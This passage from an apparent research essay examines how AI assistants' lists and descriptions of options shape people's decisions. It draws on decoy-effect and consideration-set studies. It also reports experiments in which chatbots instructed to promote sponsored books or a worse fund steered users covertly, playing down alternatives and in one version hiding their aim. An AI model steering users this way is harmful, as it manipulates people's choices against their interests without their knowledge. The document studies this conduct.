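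Suppose the daughter writes that she is leaning towards the care home. Going by this experiment, an assistant would probably give her several reasons in favour and a couple against, perhaps including her mother's attachment to her house. That might be enough to stop a move she would regret. But an answer could cover the care home's advantages and drawbacks fairly and still never mention carers who visit during the day.

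If the daughter's real doubt is whether her mother should leave home at all, adding visiting carers would help more than adding sheltered housing, because her mother would have to leave home for sheltered housing too. A trial stay in the care home differs little from the daughter's original idea, but it could show her how her mother copes there. In terms of the table, the trial stay raises her chance of picking the better option.

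She may also have compared options before she typed her question. The Heath Brothers discuss a woman deciding whether to move to Chicago, and judge her yes-or-no question reasonable because she had already considered a new job and other ways of meeting people. A daughter who has spent two years trying visiting carers and a day centre might type the same question as one whose mother fell for the first time last night, and the assistant won't know which one it is talking to unless it asks.

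## What happens to options that are left out or barely described?

The daughter could correct for a short list by assuming that the assistant has missed something and allowing for it. In the 1970s, psychologists tested whether people make this kind of correction, using a diagram of reasons a car won't start.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to analyse how a complex system can fail. The tree sorted the reasons a car might not start into branches, such as a weak battery or a defective fuel system, with a last branch for "all other problems". People were asked to imagine 100 occasions on which a car failed to start and to say how many belonged to each branch. Some saw a tree with seven branches, while others saw the same tree with three of the seven removed.

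Cutting a branch doesn't stop its causes from occurring, so people should have counted those cases under "all other problems". People who saw the full tree put about 8 cases out of 100 there, and about 39 on the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. When the researchers cut those three branches, "all other problems" should have risen to about 47, but it rose only to about 14. In another version, without the battery, fuel and engine branches, it should have risen to about 61, but it rose only to about 23. People moved roughly a sixth of the missing cases to "all other problems" in the first version and just over a quarter in the second, and spread the rest among the causes they could still see.

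Experienced mechanics did better, but their figure for "all other problems" still rose only about half as much as it should have. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who know more about a subject correct more for the missing branches, but still not enough. The daughter has probably never arranged care for anyone, so she is more like the ordinary drivers than the mechanics.

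One explanation is that people can't easily think of causes they aren't shown. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation and two others, ambiguity and credibility. People may think of a missing cause but count it under a remaining branch because the labels are ambiguous, or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. Russo and Kolzow varied the credibility of the story behind the tree and separately recorded which causes people came up with.

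It matters which explanation applies to an assistant's list. If the daughter assumes that a good assistant would have mentioned anything worth doing, a note that the list is incomplete might correct her, but it wouldn't help her think of her brother.

The amount of detail an option gets can also affect how people judge it. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Koehler argue that people judge the same event differently when it is described differently. Spelling out the parts of a possibility makes it seem more likely and its rival less likely. In the theory, each description has a degree of support *s*, and the judged probability of *A* rather than *B* is *s(A)*/(*s(A)* + *s(B)*).

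Suppose the daughter is wondering whether her mother could be safe at home. With made-up numbers, "she could manage at home somehow" might have a support of 2 and "she needs a care home" a support of 3, so the daughter would judge the probability of her mother managing at home to be 40 per cent. If the assistant instead lists rails, a fall alarm and daily visits, each might have a support of 1.5, for a total of 4.5. The judged probability would then rise to 60 per cent, even though "somehow" already covered all three options and nothing about her mother has changed.

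*Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of a 2003 study, tested a related effect, in which dividing up the possibilities differently changes how likely people think each one is. It found support for the effect, but the effect depended on context more than expected. So the fault-tree figures are a poor guide to how much people would under-correct for a missing option in other settings. They also concern beliefs about causes, whereas the daughter has to choose what to do.

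### Choosing the best of what you notice

Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, give a simple account of how someone chooses when she may overlook options. She ranks the options clearly, but notices each one only with some probability *g*, independently of the others. She then picks the best of those she has noticed. So she chooses option *a* only if she notices it and overlooks everything she would have liked better:

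*P(a)* = *g(a)* × ∏ (1 − *g(b)*), where the product covers every option *b* that she ranks above *a*.

If she notices nothing at all, she leaves things as they are.

Suppose that sharing the visits with her brother would suit the daughter best, followed by sheltered housing and then the care home, and ignore her other possibilities. She notices any option the assistant describes properly with probability 0.95. The probability that she thinks of sharing the visits falls to 0.60 if the assistant mentions her brother only in passing, and to 0.20 if it leaves him out. All three figures are invented, but 0.20 isn't especially pessimistic, since only 7 per cent of the Oklahoma students thought of improving the trolley, the best answer to their parking problem.

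| What the daughter chooses | Brother described properly | Brother mentioned in passing | Brother left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share the visits with her brother | 95.0% | 60.0% | 20.0% |
| Sheltered housing | 4.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% |
| Care home | 0.2% | 1.9% | 3.8% |
| No change | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The 76 per cent, for example, is the chance that she notices sheltered housing (0.95) times the chance that she doesn't think of her brother (0.80).

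How much she loses depends on how good the next option is. If sharing the visits scores 100, sheltered housing 80, the care home 60 and no change 0, her expected score falls from 98.9 to 83.1 when the assistant leaves her brother out. This loss of 15.8 points is the 0.75 drop in *g* times the gap between 100 and the 78.9 she would average without him. If sheltered housing scored 95 instead of 80, she would lose only about 5 points.

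Leaving out the care home would do this daughter almost no harm, because she nearly always picks something she likes better. It would do much more harm to a daughter who ranks the care home first.

In the model, noticing one option doesn't affect whether the daughter notices another, although reading about a day centre might well remind her of visiting carers. The model also leaves out decoys, which change the choice among the other options. Her ranking stays the same however the assistant describes the options, so a grudging description can only make her overlook an option. In real life, it could also make her like the option less.

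### Sponsored books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Princeton University researchers Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how far a chatbot can steer people's choices through what it writes about each option. They registered their predictions and methods, then ran two experiments with 2,012 American e-book readers. Each person browsed a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle books and picked one to receive afterwards. The researchers had secretly designated a random fifth of the books each person saw as "sponsored".

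Some people used an ordinary search page, which showed ten books at a time with the two sponsored ones at the top. Everyone else chatted with one of five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, or one of two Chinese models, Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2. All five were frontier systems when the experiments took place in January and February 2026. Each time a model searched the catalogue, it got five books, one of them sponsored.

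In one version, the chatbot put the sponsored book first and described every book neutrally. In the other three, the researchers instructed the model to persuade people to pick sponsored books. One of these had no other changes, while another added "Sponsored" labels and a warning that the chatbot would promote some books. In the last, the researchers also told the model to hide what it was doing.

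| Version | People who chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot lists sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot promotes sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot promotes them, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot promotes them and hides its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time. The actual rate was 61.2 per cent, which means people were about six times as likely to pick any given sponsored book as any given unsponsored one. When the chatbot hid its aim, they were still nearly three times as likely to do so.

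Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference alone, since the 4.4-point gap could easily be due to chance. The large increase came when the chatbot was instructed to persuade. The five models didn't differ significantly from one another.

The share of people choosing sponsored books was 5.7 points lower with the labels and warning, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Labels may still have an effect, because a rough 95 per cent interval based on the standard errors runs from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. The labelled version also ran two weeks after the unlabelled one, with different people. Even a 12-point fall would have left nearly half of participants choosing a sponsored book.

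Afterwards, the researchers asked people whether they had noticed any steering and, if so, towards which books. The detection score is the share of the books a person named that were sponsored, or zero if the person noticed nothing. Most people scored zero. When the chatbot promoted books without labels, 22.3 per cent of people reported bias, and on average 80.1 per cent of the books they named were sponsored. When it hid its aim, those figures were 14.6 and 68.0 per cent.

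The score for the labelled version is surprisingly low, given that the labels showed people the answer. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels but didn't connect them with bias in the chatbot's advice. Some may also have thought that labelled promotion isn't "bias", in which case the score understates how much they noticed.

It is harder to say whether the steering left people with worse books. The researchers offered everyone a dollar in place of the book they had picked. Between 30.3 and 38.7 per cent kept the book, with no significant differences between versions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots had genuinely convinced people. The result is some evidence that people didn't value the promoted books less. But someone can be content with her book and still have missed one she would have liked more, because the chatbot gave her no reason to look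 at it.

The researchers then revealed which books had been sponsored and repeated the offer. The share of people who kept their book fell by about 5 points in each of the three versions with a persuasive chatbot, and by 3.2 points in the version where the chatbot had only listed sponsored books first. It barely changed in the search page version. Most people who had kept their book the first time kept it again.

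All the large effects come from models that the researchers had instructed to persuade. They show what a company could do with a chatbot if it wanted to sell something, and they don't measure what an assistant does when nobody has given it a product to push. The neutral version can't settle that either, because there the models used the catalogue's own descriptions. (Whether such steering counts as manipulation is a separate question.)

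The setting probably made people easier to steer than they would be in an important decision. The Kindle books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, and the researchers had asked people not to look them up elsewhere. But the researchers had also picked the sponsored books at random. A real advertiser could choose which product to promote to whom, and might steer people more effectively.

### Warnings and flat descriptions

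Salvi and colleagues also studied how the chatbots had persuaded people. They listed eleven techniques, six that make a book sound better and five that make it sound worse, and had three other AI models check every description for these techniques. They counted a technique as present only if all three models agreed.

When the chatbot promoted books without labeling them as sponsored, superlatives and emotional language were 96 percentage points more common in its descriptions of those books than of the others. Links to the reader's tastes were 65 points more common. Outright false praise was rare, with a difference of 3 points. Caveats and warnings were 55 points more common for unsponsored books, and flat descriptions that gave no reason to be interested were 42 points more common. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average.

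The invented answer to the daughter is lopsided in a similar way, although nobody told that assistant to sell anything. Its warnings may well be true, but it gives none about the care home and describes sheltered housing in only one flat sentence.

To see which techniques went with success, the researchers worked out, for each conversation, how much more often each technique favoured the sponsored books. They put all eleven differences into one regression:

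*Y* = *α* + Σ *β_k* *Δ_k* + controls for the version and the model.

*Y* is 1 if the person chose a sponsored book and 0 if not, and *Δ_k* is the difference for technique *k*. For warnings, *β* was 20.9 percentage points. With the other techniques held equal, a conversation was 20.9 points more likely to end in a sponsored choice if every unsponsored book came with a warning and no sponsored book did than if warnings were equally common for both. Flat descriptions came next at 18.9 points, followed by links to the reader's tastes at 11.8. Superlatives and emotional language were not significantly associated with choosing a sponsored book.

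Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots influenced people more by playing down the alternatives than by praising the sponsored books. This conclusion fits the idea that people overlook options they have been given no reason to consider, but it is less well supported than the finding that the chatbots persuaded people.

Praise may have looked useless only because nearly every sponsored book got it, which left few conversations without it for comparison. The intervals around the estimates also overlap a lot. The interval is 10.9 to 31.0 points for warnings and 3.8 to 19.8 for links to the reader's tastes, so the techniques could rank differently. The two researchers who tested the coding by hand agreed less about flat descriptions than about any other technique.

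A bigger problem is that the models chose their techniques to suit the conversation. Suppose a reader says she loves slow historical novels, and the sponsored book is one. The model can then reasonably warn her that the thriller next to it may not be for her. She picks the historical novel, as she probably would have done anyway, but in the regression her choice counts as an effect of the warning. To show that warnings and flat descriptions cause the effect, researchers would have to assign them to books at random.

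The instruction to hide the aim comes a little closer to such a test, because the researchers controlled it. With that instruction, the gap in flat descriptions shrank from 42 points to 8, the gap in warnings from 55 to 38, and the gap in links to the reader's tastes from 65 to 33. The share of people choosing sponsored books fell by 20.5 points, and the changes in technique statistically account for 11.8 of those points. But these techniques all changed at once, so the comparison can't show how much any one of them contributed.

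### The worse of two funds

There is no correct choice of novel, so the book experiments can't show whether people made mistakes. The online experiment in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) gave people a choice with a right answer. Each participant decided how much of a regular income to put into an index fund, which follows the market, and then chose between two providers of the same imaginary fund.

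Each provider took a fixed fee *β* from every payment and a share *α* of the final sum. Someone who pays in *x* each time ends up with

(*x* − *β*)(1 − *α*)*G*,

where *G* depends only on how the market moves. Since *G* is the same for both providers, one of them leaves her with more money whatever the market does. The worse one is "dominated", in economists' terms.

People can easily get this wrong. In a made-up example, provider A charges 1 per payment and 10 per cent at the end, while provider B charges 2 per payment and 5 per cent at the end. For payments of 50, A leaves the investor with 49 × 0.90 = 44.1 times *G*, and B with 48 × 0.95 = 45.6 times *G*. For payments of 10, A leaves her with more than B, 8.1 times *G* compared with 7.6 times *G*. For payments of 20, both leave her with the same amount.

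Some participants could consult a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, with instructions to promote one provider picked at random. When it promoted the better provider, the share of people choosing well was 23.6 percentage points higher than among people with no advice. When it promoted the worse one, the share was 29.3 points lower. These effects nearly cancel out, so a chatbot that promotes providers at random doesn't help people on average. The benefit depends on which provider it promotes, and a bank may earn more from the worse one.

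Telling people about this kind of interest didn't help them here either. Some participants were told that the chatbot came from their bank, which had a financial interest in their choice, but the chatbot influenced them about as much as it did the others.

Greubel and colleagues also paid some participants a commission to promote a provider to others by chat. These human advisers changed people's choices too, but the bank's chatbot had a larger effect, by 9.9 points when promoting the better provider and 13.6 points when promoting the worse one. People who worked as financial advisers came closer to the chatbot but still had less effect. The researchers tentatively attribute the chatbot's advantage to better arguments. Their main evidence is a persuasiveness score from GPT-5 mini, the same model that had given the advice, and it may give higher scores to its own style of writing.

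The investors could see both providers when they chose, so anyone who did the arithmetic could have caught the bad advice. The daughter can't make that check for an option missing from her list.

### Do people look beyond the list?

People can still find an option the assistant leaves out if they search elsewhere or ask for more suggestions. There is no good direct measure of how often they do this. Citation Labs has studied how people use AI shortlists, but it is a marketing firm, and its study covered only 48 people, so a simple percentage can have a margin of error of 14 points.

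Independent research gives some indirect evidence. The Pew Research Center (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, tracked the browsing of 900 American adults during March 2025. When a results page had an AI summary, they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of visits and on a link inside the summary in 1 per cent. When there was no summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15 per cent of visits. Part of the gap may come from differences in the questions, since Google doesn't show summaries for every search and some questions need no further reading. Findings about looking up a fact also may not apply to a decision such as choosing care for a parent.

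In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) gave people tasks about buying a car and randomly assigned them to an ordinary search engine or a chat-based tool. This avoids the problem of people bringing different questions to each tool. The people with the chat tool made fewer queries and finished sooner. They did about as well on routine tasks, but tended to rely on the tool even when it was wrong. The experiment wasn't about missing options, but it suggests that people check less when they are given a ready-made answer.

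A rough calculation shows how much depends on asking for more options. Suppose the daughter has a 10 per cent chance of thinking of her brother by herself, she asks the assistant "What else?" one time in four, and its second answer mentions him half the time. Her chance of considering him is then 1 − 0.90 × 0.875, or about 21 per cent, close to the 0.20 in the example above. If she always asked, it would rise to 1 − 0.90 × 0.50, or 55 per cent, which is still well below the 95 per cent she would have had if the first answer had described the option properly.

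## How does adding an option change the choice among the others?

Adding an option can change what people choose even if almost nobody picks the new one. This can't happen in Manzini and Mariotti's model, which gave the figures for the missing brother. In that model, adding an option never makes any of the others more likely to be chosen. A new option that the daughter likes better than sheltered housing makes her less likely to pick sheltered housing, and one she likes less doesn't change her chance of picking it.

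Economists call this property *regularity*. Suppose *x* is on a menu *A*, and a longer menu *B* has everything on *A* and something more. Regularity then requires that

*P*(*x* from *A*) ≥ *P*(*x* from *B*).

A café that sells tea and coffee shouldn't sell more tea because it has added orange juice. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) wrote in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* that most models of choice assumed this principle, called regularity, and that experiments had supported it. They tried to violate it by adding an option that was plainly worse than one of the others.

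### Attraction, compromise and similarity

In one of their examples, a six-pack of beer costs $1.80 and scores 50 out of 100 for quality, while another costs $2.60 and scores 70. Some people will pay 80 cents for the extra 20 points and others won't. Suppose buyers split evenly between the two. (The shares in the next three tables are invented.)

The *attraction effect* is an increase in the share of people who choose one option, the target, after someone adds a decoy. The decoy is clearly worse than the target but not clearly worse than the target's main rival, the competitor.

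| Beer | Price | Quality | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | $1.80 | 50 | 50% | 59% |
| Competitor | $2.60 | 70 | 50% | 39% |
| Decoy | $1.80 | 40 | – | 2% |

The target costs the same as the decoy and tastes better. The competitor tastes better still but costs more, so only the target is at least as good as the decoy on both price and taste. Adding the decoy increases the target's share, which violates regularity.

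The *compromise effect* is a rise in an option's share of choices when an added option makes it the middle one. Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik (2026), in *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*, credit it to Simonson (1989).

| Beer | Price | Quality | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | $1.80 | 50 | 50% | 30% |
| Middle | $2.60 | 70 | 50% | 55% |
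| Expensive | $3.40 | 90 | – | 15% |

This also breaks regularity, but a weaker version of the effect doesn't. If the expensive beer took 25 per cent of buyers, the middle one might fall to 45 per cent and the cheap one to 30. The middle beer would then have gained relative to the cheap one without gaining any buyers overall.

The *similarity effect* is a fall in an option's share when someone adds a close substitute for it.

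| Beer | Price | Quality | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | $1.80 | 50 | 50% | 48% |
| Better | $2.60 | 70 | 50% | 27% |
| Near-copy of the better one | $2.70 | 71 | – | 25% |

Neither original beer gains share here, so regularity holds. The similarity effect does break a stricter rule, that a new option takes buyers from the others in proportion to their existing shares. Under that rule, each original beer would have kept 37.5 per cent. Huber and his co-authors trace the idea that new options mostly take buyers from the options most like them to Tversky (1972), whose theory of elimination by aspects explains it well. A buyer who cares only about quality used to have one good beer to choose and now has two, so the two split those buyers.

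A decoy usually resembles its target, so the similarity effect predicts that adding the decoy will make people less likely to choose the target. In the attraction effect, people choose the target more often after the decoy is added.

### The first experiment and the famous one

Huber and colleagues asked 153 business students to choose a car, a restaurant, a beer, a lottery, a camera film and a television set, with each option described by two numbers. Some students saw a decoy for one option, and others saw a decoy for its rival. Two weeks later, 93 of the 153 students chose again without the decoys.

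In comparisons between different groups of students, adding a decoy raised its target's share by 9.2 percentage points on average. The average was 16 points for televisions but only 2 for lotteries. In the most quoted case, one car's share rose from 44 to 66 per cent, though fewer than 40 students saw that decoy. Students chose a decoy only 2 per cent of the time.

When the researchers compared each student's earlier and later choices, the gain was just 3 points, from 53 to 56 per cent. Huber and colleagues suspect many students simply repeated their earlier choices. Of the 109 switches between target and competitor, 69 were in the direction the decoy was expected to push.

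Most people who have heard of decoys know a more dramatic case, which Wikipedia's *Decoy effect* retells from Dan Ariely's book *Predictably Irrational*. *The Economist* once advertised a web subscription for $59, a print subscription for $125, and both together for $125. When Ariely offered these to his students, 16 per cent chose the web, none chose print alone and 84 per cent chose the combination. When he removed the print-only offer, 68 per cent chose the web and 32 per cent the combination.

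Adding an option that nobody chose seems to have changed the choices of about half the class, but this is a classroom demonstration and the effect is far larger than in the 1982 experiment. The print-only offer also gives readers information, since it shows that print costs $125 by itself and that the web access therefore comes free.

### Why a useless option might matter

A decoy may give people a reason to choose the target. Someone deciding between a cheap beer and a good one has to trade price against quality, but the cheap beer is clearly better than the decoy, and she can use that to justify choosing it. Ariely and Wallsten (1995), in *Seeking subjective dominance in multidimensional space*, similarly propose that people look for ways to simplify the task. On this account, the effect should disappear if people don't notice that the target is better than the decoy, and grow if they expect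 to defend their choice to someone else. The exact position of the decoy shouldn't matter much as long as the comparison is easy.

The decoy's position did matter in the 1982 experiment. Decoys that were worse than the target only on its weak point, like the $1.80 beer with a score of 40, raised the target's share by 13 points on average. Decoys that were worse only on its strong point, like a $2.20 beer with a score of 50, raised it by 4 points, which wasn't statistically significant. Both kinds are easy to recognise as worse than the target, so having a reason to choose the target can't be the whole explanation.

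Another explanation is that the decoy makes the competitor's lead in quality look smaller. The competitor leads the target by 20 quality points, which is the entire range when only those two beers are on offer. A decoy scoring 40 widens the range to 30 points, so the lead is two thirds of it. A decoy scoring 30 widens the range to 40 points, so the lead is half of it. If people judge differences against the range they see, the worse decoy should help the target more, but both kinds of decoy raised the target's share by about 13 points.

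Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, use three cars to illustrate a related idea called trade-off contrast. Car A gets 25 miles per gallon and costs $25,000, car B gets 35 and costs $35,000, and car C gets 36 and costs $42,000. Moving from A to B costs $1,000 for each extra mile per gallon, while moving from B to C costs $7,000. Seeing C can therefore make B look like a bargain. People can make this calculation only if both features are given as numbers, so the account predicts no effect when one of them is shown in a photograph.

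In other theories, the decoy affects attention. Basu Mallik and colleagues analyse a rule in which people attend to some features more than others and give each option credit for its rank on each feature. Adding a $2.20 beer with a score of 40 moves the competitor from second to third on price, while the target is still first on price and second on quality. Only the order counts, which would explain why making a decoy much worse didn't strengthen its effect. But the rule can't produce the compromise effect, so at least one of these effects needs another explanation.

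*Associative Networks in Decision Making* (Li, Tang and Zhang, 2026) also attributes the effect to attention. It adds links between options to Manzini and Mariotti's model, in which people can overlook options. If a person notices the decoy, the link brings the target to mind as well.

For illustration, suppose that half of buyers prefer the target and half the competitor, and that everyone has a 0.6 chance of noticing each beer. With two beers, each gets 42 per cent of buyers and 16 per cent buy nothing. Once there is a decoy linked to the target, a buyer overlooks the target only if she misses both of them, so her chance of considering it rises from 0.6 to 1 − 0.4², or 0.84. The target's share rises to 58.8 per cent and the competitor's falls to 34.8 per cent. The decoy has no effect in this model if buyers already notice every beer, so the model fits a crowded shop better than a questionnaire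 that lists only three.

### Options that people can see but can't have

In Li and colleagues' model, a sold-out decoy works as well as an available one, because people only have to see it. The other accounts also allow for a sold-out decoy to work, since it could still widen the range of quality or give someone a reason to prefer the target.

Li and colleagues cite two experimental studies in which options that people couldn't select still affected their choices. In Soltani and co-authors (2012), such decoys produced both attraction and compromise effects. Chadd and co-authors (2021) gave people choices with an objectively best answer. People made worse decisions and took longer when they were shown unavailable options, and they were willing to pay quite a lot not to see them.

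An assistant could easily include an unavailable option by accident, because it may not know which care homes have a free room, or that the sheltered housing it suggests has a two-year waiting list. The daughter will find out when she rings up, but by then the unavailable place may already have affected how she sees the others.

### Numbers, pictures and words

Frederick and his co-authors noticed that nearly all the evidence for the attraction effect came from options described by pairs of numbers. Shoppers rarely choose that way; someone buying a television, for example, looks at the pictures on the screens.

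In 19 studies, people could see, taste or read about at least one feature of the options. One choice was between an orange, an apple and a mouldy orange, and another was between ordinary cherry Kool-Aid, ordinary grape and watered-down grape. None of the 19 studies produced a significant attraction effect. In a choice between bottled waters, adding a brand called Duck Fart reduced Volvic's share from 70 to 52 per cent. Such a fall is called a repulsion effect, and this was the only significant one in the 19 studies.

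To check that the numbers made the difference, researchers tested the same choices in two formats. In one experiment with gambles, some people saw the chances as percentages and others saw them as the shaded part of a wheel. People could take a 73 per cent chance of $197 or a 28 per cent chance of $516. The decoy was a 23 per cent chance of $507.

| Choice | How people saw the odds or quality | Target's share without decoy | Target's share with decoy |
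|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles, large prizes | Percentages | 14% | 28% |
| Gambles, large prizes | Wheel | 24% | 26% |
| Gambles, small prizes | Percentages | 21% | 37% |
| Gambles, small prizes | Wheel | 34% | 35% |
| Televisions | Rating | 33% | 57% |
| Televisions | Photograph | 53% | 35% |

The fall for televisions with photographs wasn't quite significant, and the researchers didn't find it again when they repeated the study with 4,033 people online. They did find the attraction effect with ratings again, although they had to adjust for many people who seemed to be clicking at random.

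Describing the options in words instead of pictures didn't produce a decoy effect either. Sen (1998) described restaurants in short phrases and reported that adding a decoy raised the target's share from 38 to 61 per cent. But that calculation left out the people who chose the decoy, who were 18 of the 46 shown it. With them included, the target's share was about 37 per cent, almost the same as without the decoy. So many chose the decoy that people evidently didn't see it as the worse restaurant. Frederick and colleagues repeated the study with 199 people and found no effect.

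They also reran an older study whose products had both ratings and verbal descriptions. They found the attraction effect with the original materials, but not when they removed the ratings and kept the descriptions.

The magazine case also failed to replicate. Among 515 picnickers in Boston, half of whom could also decline to subscribe, adding the print-only offer did not significantly change the share who chose the combined subscription. Among those who could not decline, that share went from 26 to 23 per cent. In an online sample of 2,003, it went from 25 to 21 per cent, though 18 per cent of people there chose print alone, which means many of them either wanted only paper or weren't reading carefully.

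Yang and Lynn (2014) also had trouble finding the effect in choices that weren't described in numbers, according to *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* (Devine, Goulding and colleagues, 2025).

Huber, Payne and Puto replied to the critics in 2014. *Decoy effect* summarises their reply as four conditions that the effect requires: people are nearly indifferent between the target and the competitor, they give both features roughly equal weight, the decoy isn't too undesirable, and it is easy to recognise as worse. A mouldy orange is arguably too undesirable, and Sen's restaurants fail the last condition.

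The results with gambles are harder to explain by the four conditions. Almost nobody picked the decoy in either experiment in the table, so people apparently saw that it was worse. In a follow-up, they also read the wheels accurately, estimating the 73 per cent chance at 71 on average and the 28 per cent chance at 28. The split between the two main gambles was closer to even with wheels than with percentages, which is a rough sign that more people were near indifference. If the four conditions were all that mattered, the effect should have been at least as strong with wheels.

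The conditions also limit how much harm a decoy can do. A person who is nearly indifferent between two options loses little, by her own standards, if a decoy moves her from one to the other. But she could lose a lot if she is indifferent only because she knows little about the options.

The decoy effect can also fail to appear when the options are described in numbers. In *Status Quo Bias and the Decoy Effect* (Costa-Gomes and Gerasimou, 2021), each person made one choice between lotteries for real money. The share choosing the target was 66 per cent without a decoy and 54 per cent with one. The fall wasn't statistically significant, but a rough 95 per cent interval runs from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of about 3, so an average gain like the one in 1982 looks unlikely for these lotteries. Each lottery had three possible prizes, which probably made the decoy harder to recognise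 than a beer with a lower score.

### Wine and flights

Devine and colleagues looked for the effect in 3.6 million wine purchases by 755,158 loyalty-card holders at a British grocery chain. They took prices from the till and quality from user ratings on the wine app Vivino. They chose 20 pairs of popular wines in which one was cheaper and the other better rated, and examined how each pair sold alongside different wines. They used the average of all the other wines that day as the "decoy".

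Sales split evenly when neither wine was better than that average on both price and rating. When the cheaper wine was better on both, it made up about 52 per cent of the pair's sales. When the more expensive wine was better on both, it made up about 51 per cent. The researchers describe the shift as roughly 1 per cent. The shift was much weaker, and perhaps absent, among people who bought wine often.

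Decoys may not explain all of even this small shift. The researchers had no record of what was on the shelves, so they inferred it from what other customers bought in the same shop on the same day. Shops choose their stock to suit local tastes, and those tastes could shift sales by a point or two without any decoy. Shoppers may also never have seen the Vivino ratings.

An experiment avoids some of these problems. In *No Evidence of Attraction Effect Among Recommended Options*, Rafai, Babutsidze and colleagues (2022) worked with a flight-search site that recommended the cheapest and the fastest itinerary above its results. The site also recommended a third itinerary, a decoy, to some users. A decoy for the fastest flight, for example, was slower than that flight and no cheaper, but faster than the cheapest one.

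Across 146,851 searches, the decoy made no detectable difference. About 17 per cent of users selected at least one itinerary, whether or not they saw the decoy. When the site could have shown a decoy for either of two flights and picked one at random, about 2 per cent of users selected the flight it was meant to help and about 2 per cent selected the other flight. The researchers checked twelve subgroups of searches, defined by factors such as device and price. They found a small effect only for trips more than four weeks away, and one result like this in twelve could easily be luck.

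The two field studies can both be right. A rough calculation from the reported test suggests that a shift as large as the average in 1982 would have shown up clearly in the flight data, but a shift of one or two points, as with the wine, would have been too small to see. The flight experiment was also a mild test, because the decoy was already in the results and the site only moved it to the top. And although the decoy was slower and more expensive, it could still be the best flight for somebody who needed to leave after work.

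Rafai and colleagues report that earlier research found a weaker effect when people already had firm preferences, and the frequent wine buyers fit that pattern. The daughter has never chosen a care home, so she is more like the occasional wine buyer.

### A decoy among care homes

The assistant's first answer to her probably contains no decoy. A care home, a live-in carer and a room in her own house differ in too many ways for one to be plainly worse than another. Decoys become possible when she settles on a care home and asks which one. Suppose the assistant replies with this table (the homes are invented):

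| Home | Weekly fee | Rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Elm House | £1,100 | 7 |
| Birch Court | £1,400 | 9 |
| Cedar Lodge | £1,550 | 9 |

Cedar Lodge is a decoy for Birch Court because it has the same rating but costs £150 more. Elm House is cheaper than both but has a lower rating. Adding Cedar Lodge also widens the gap between the lowest and highest fees from £300 to £450, so the extra £300 for Birch Court may look smaller. This kind of decoy worked best in the 1982 study.

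The assistant could instead describe the same homes in prose. Elm House is friendly, a little old-fashioned and the cheapest of the three. Birch Court is newer and well run, with a garden, but costs more. Cedar Lodge also has a very good reputation and a big sunny lounge, but its price is at the top end.

The experiments suggest that the table could push her towards Birch Court. The prose probably wouldn't, because it doesn't show her that Cedar Lodge is the worse deal, and the lounge gives her a reason to choose Cedar Lodge. She might even choose it over Birch Court, as the similarity effect predicts. This is an inference from studies of beers, televisions and restaurants, none of which used a chat answer. Prose that gave all the fees and ratings would have an effect somewhere between those of the table and the current prose. When Frederick and his co-authors gave people numbers together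 with pictures or words, they found the attraction effect in two cases out of five.

It is hard to guess how much an added option in the table would shift her choice. A chat answer with three homes looks much more like a laboratory questionnaire than a supermarket shelf, so the effect may be larger than the 1 per cent in the wine data. But she can also visit the homes, and the effect may be smaller because what she sees there won't be expressed in numbers.

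The format matters because an assistant can switch between prose and tables without changing the options. If the daughter reads the paragraph about the sunny lounge and then asks for a table of fees and ratings, she'll see two options rated nine, one at £1,400 and Cedar Lodge at £1,550, which turns Cedar Lodge into a decoy.

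## Does AI advice protect people from decoys or pass them on?

The daughter could ask the assistant whether the table of three care homes is biasing her choice. Marketing books explain decoys at length, so a model could probably recognise Cedar Lodge as one and warn her. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a consultancy that began as a unit of the British government, expected AI advice to weaken the decoy effect. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes an August 2025 experiment that tested this on 3,793 adults in the UK and the US.

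The participants imagined choosing a magazine subscription from much the same offers as Ariely's students, $59 for the web or $125 for print and web. Half also saw the decoy, print alone for $125. BIT randomly assigned people to four groups. The first had no AI. The second could choose to chat with an assistant running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the third had to send it at least one message before answering. The fourth also had to consult the assistant, but BIT had instructed this version to ask questions that would help people reflect, without giving them answers.

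| Group | Chose the cheap subscription, no decoy | Chose it with the decoy | Fall | Finished the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 68% | 10 points | 94% |
| AI on request | 83% | 65% | 18 points | 83% |
| Had to consult the AI | 85% | 55% | 30 points | 70% |
| Had to consult the reflective AI | 81% | 64% | 17 points | 65% |

The decoy reduced the cheap subscription's share by 20 percentage points more among people who had to consult the AI than among people without it (95 per cent interval about 12 to 28). The shares for the cheap subscription are approximate because they come from adding up BIT's regression estimates.

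### How the AI named the decoy and recommended the target

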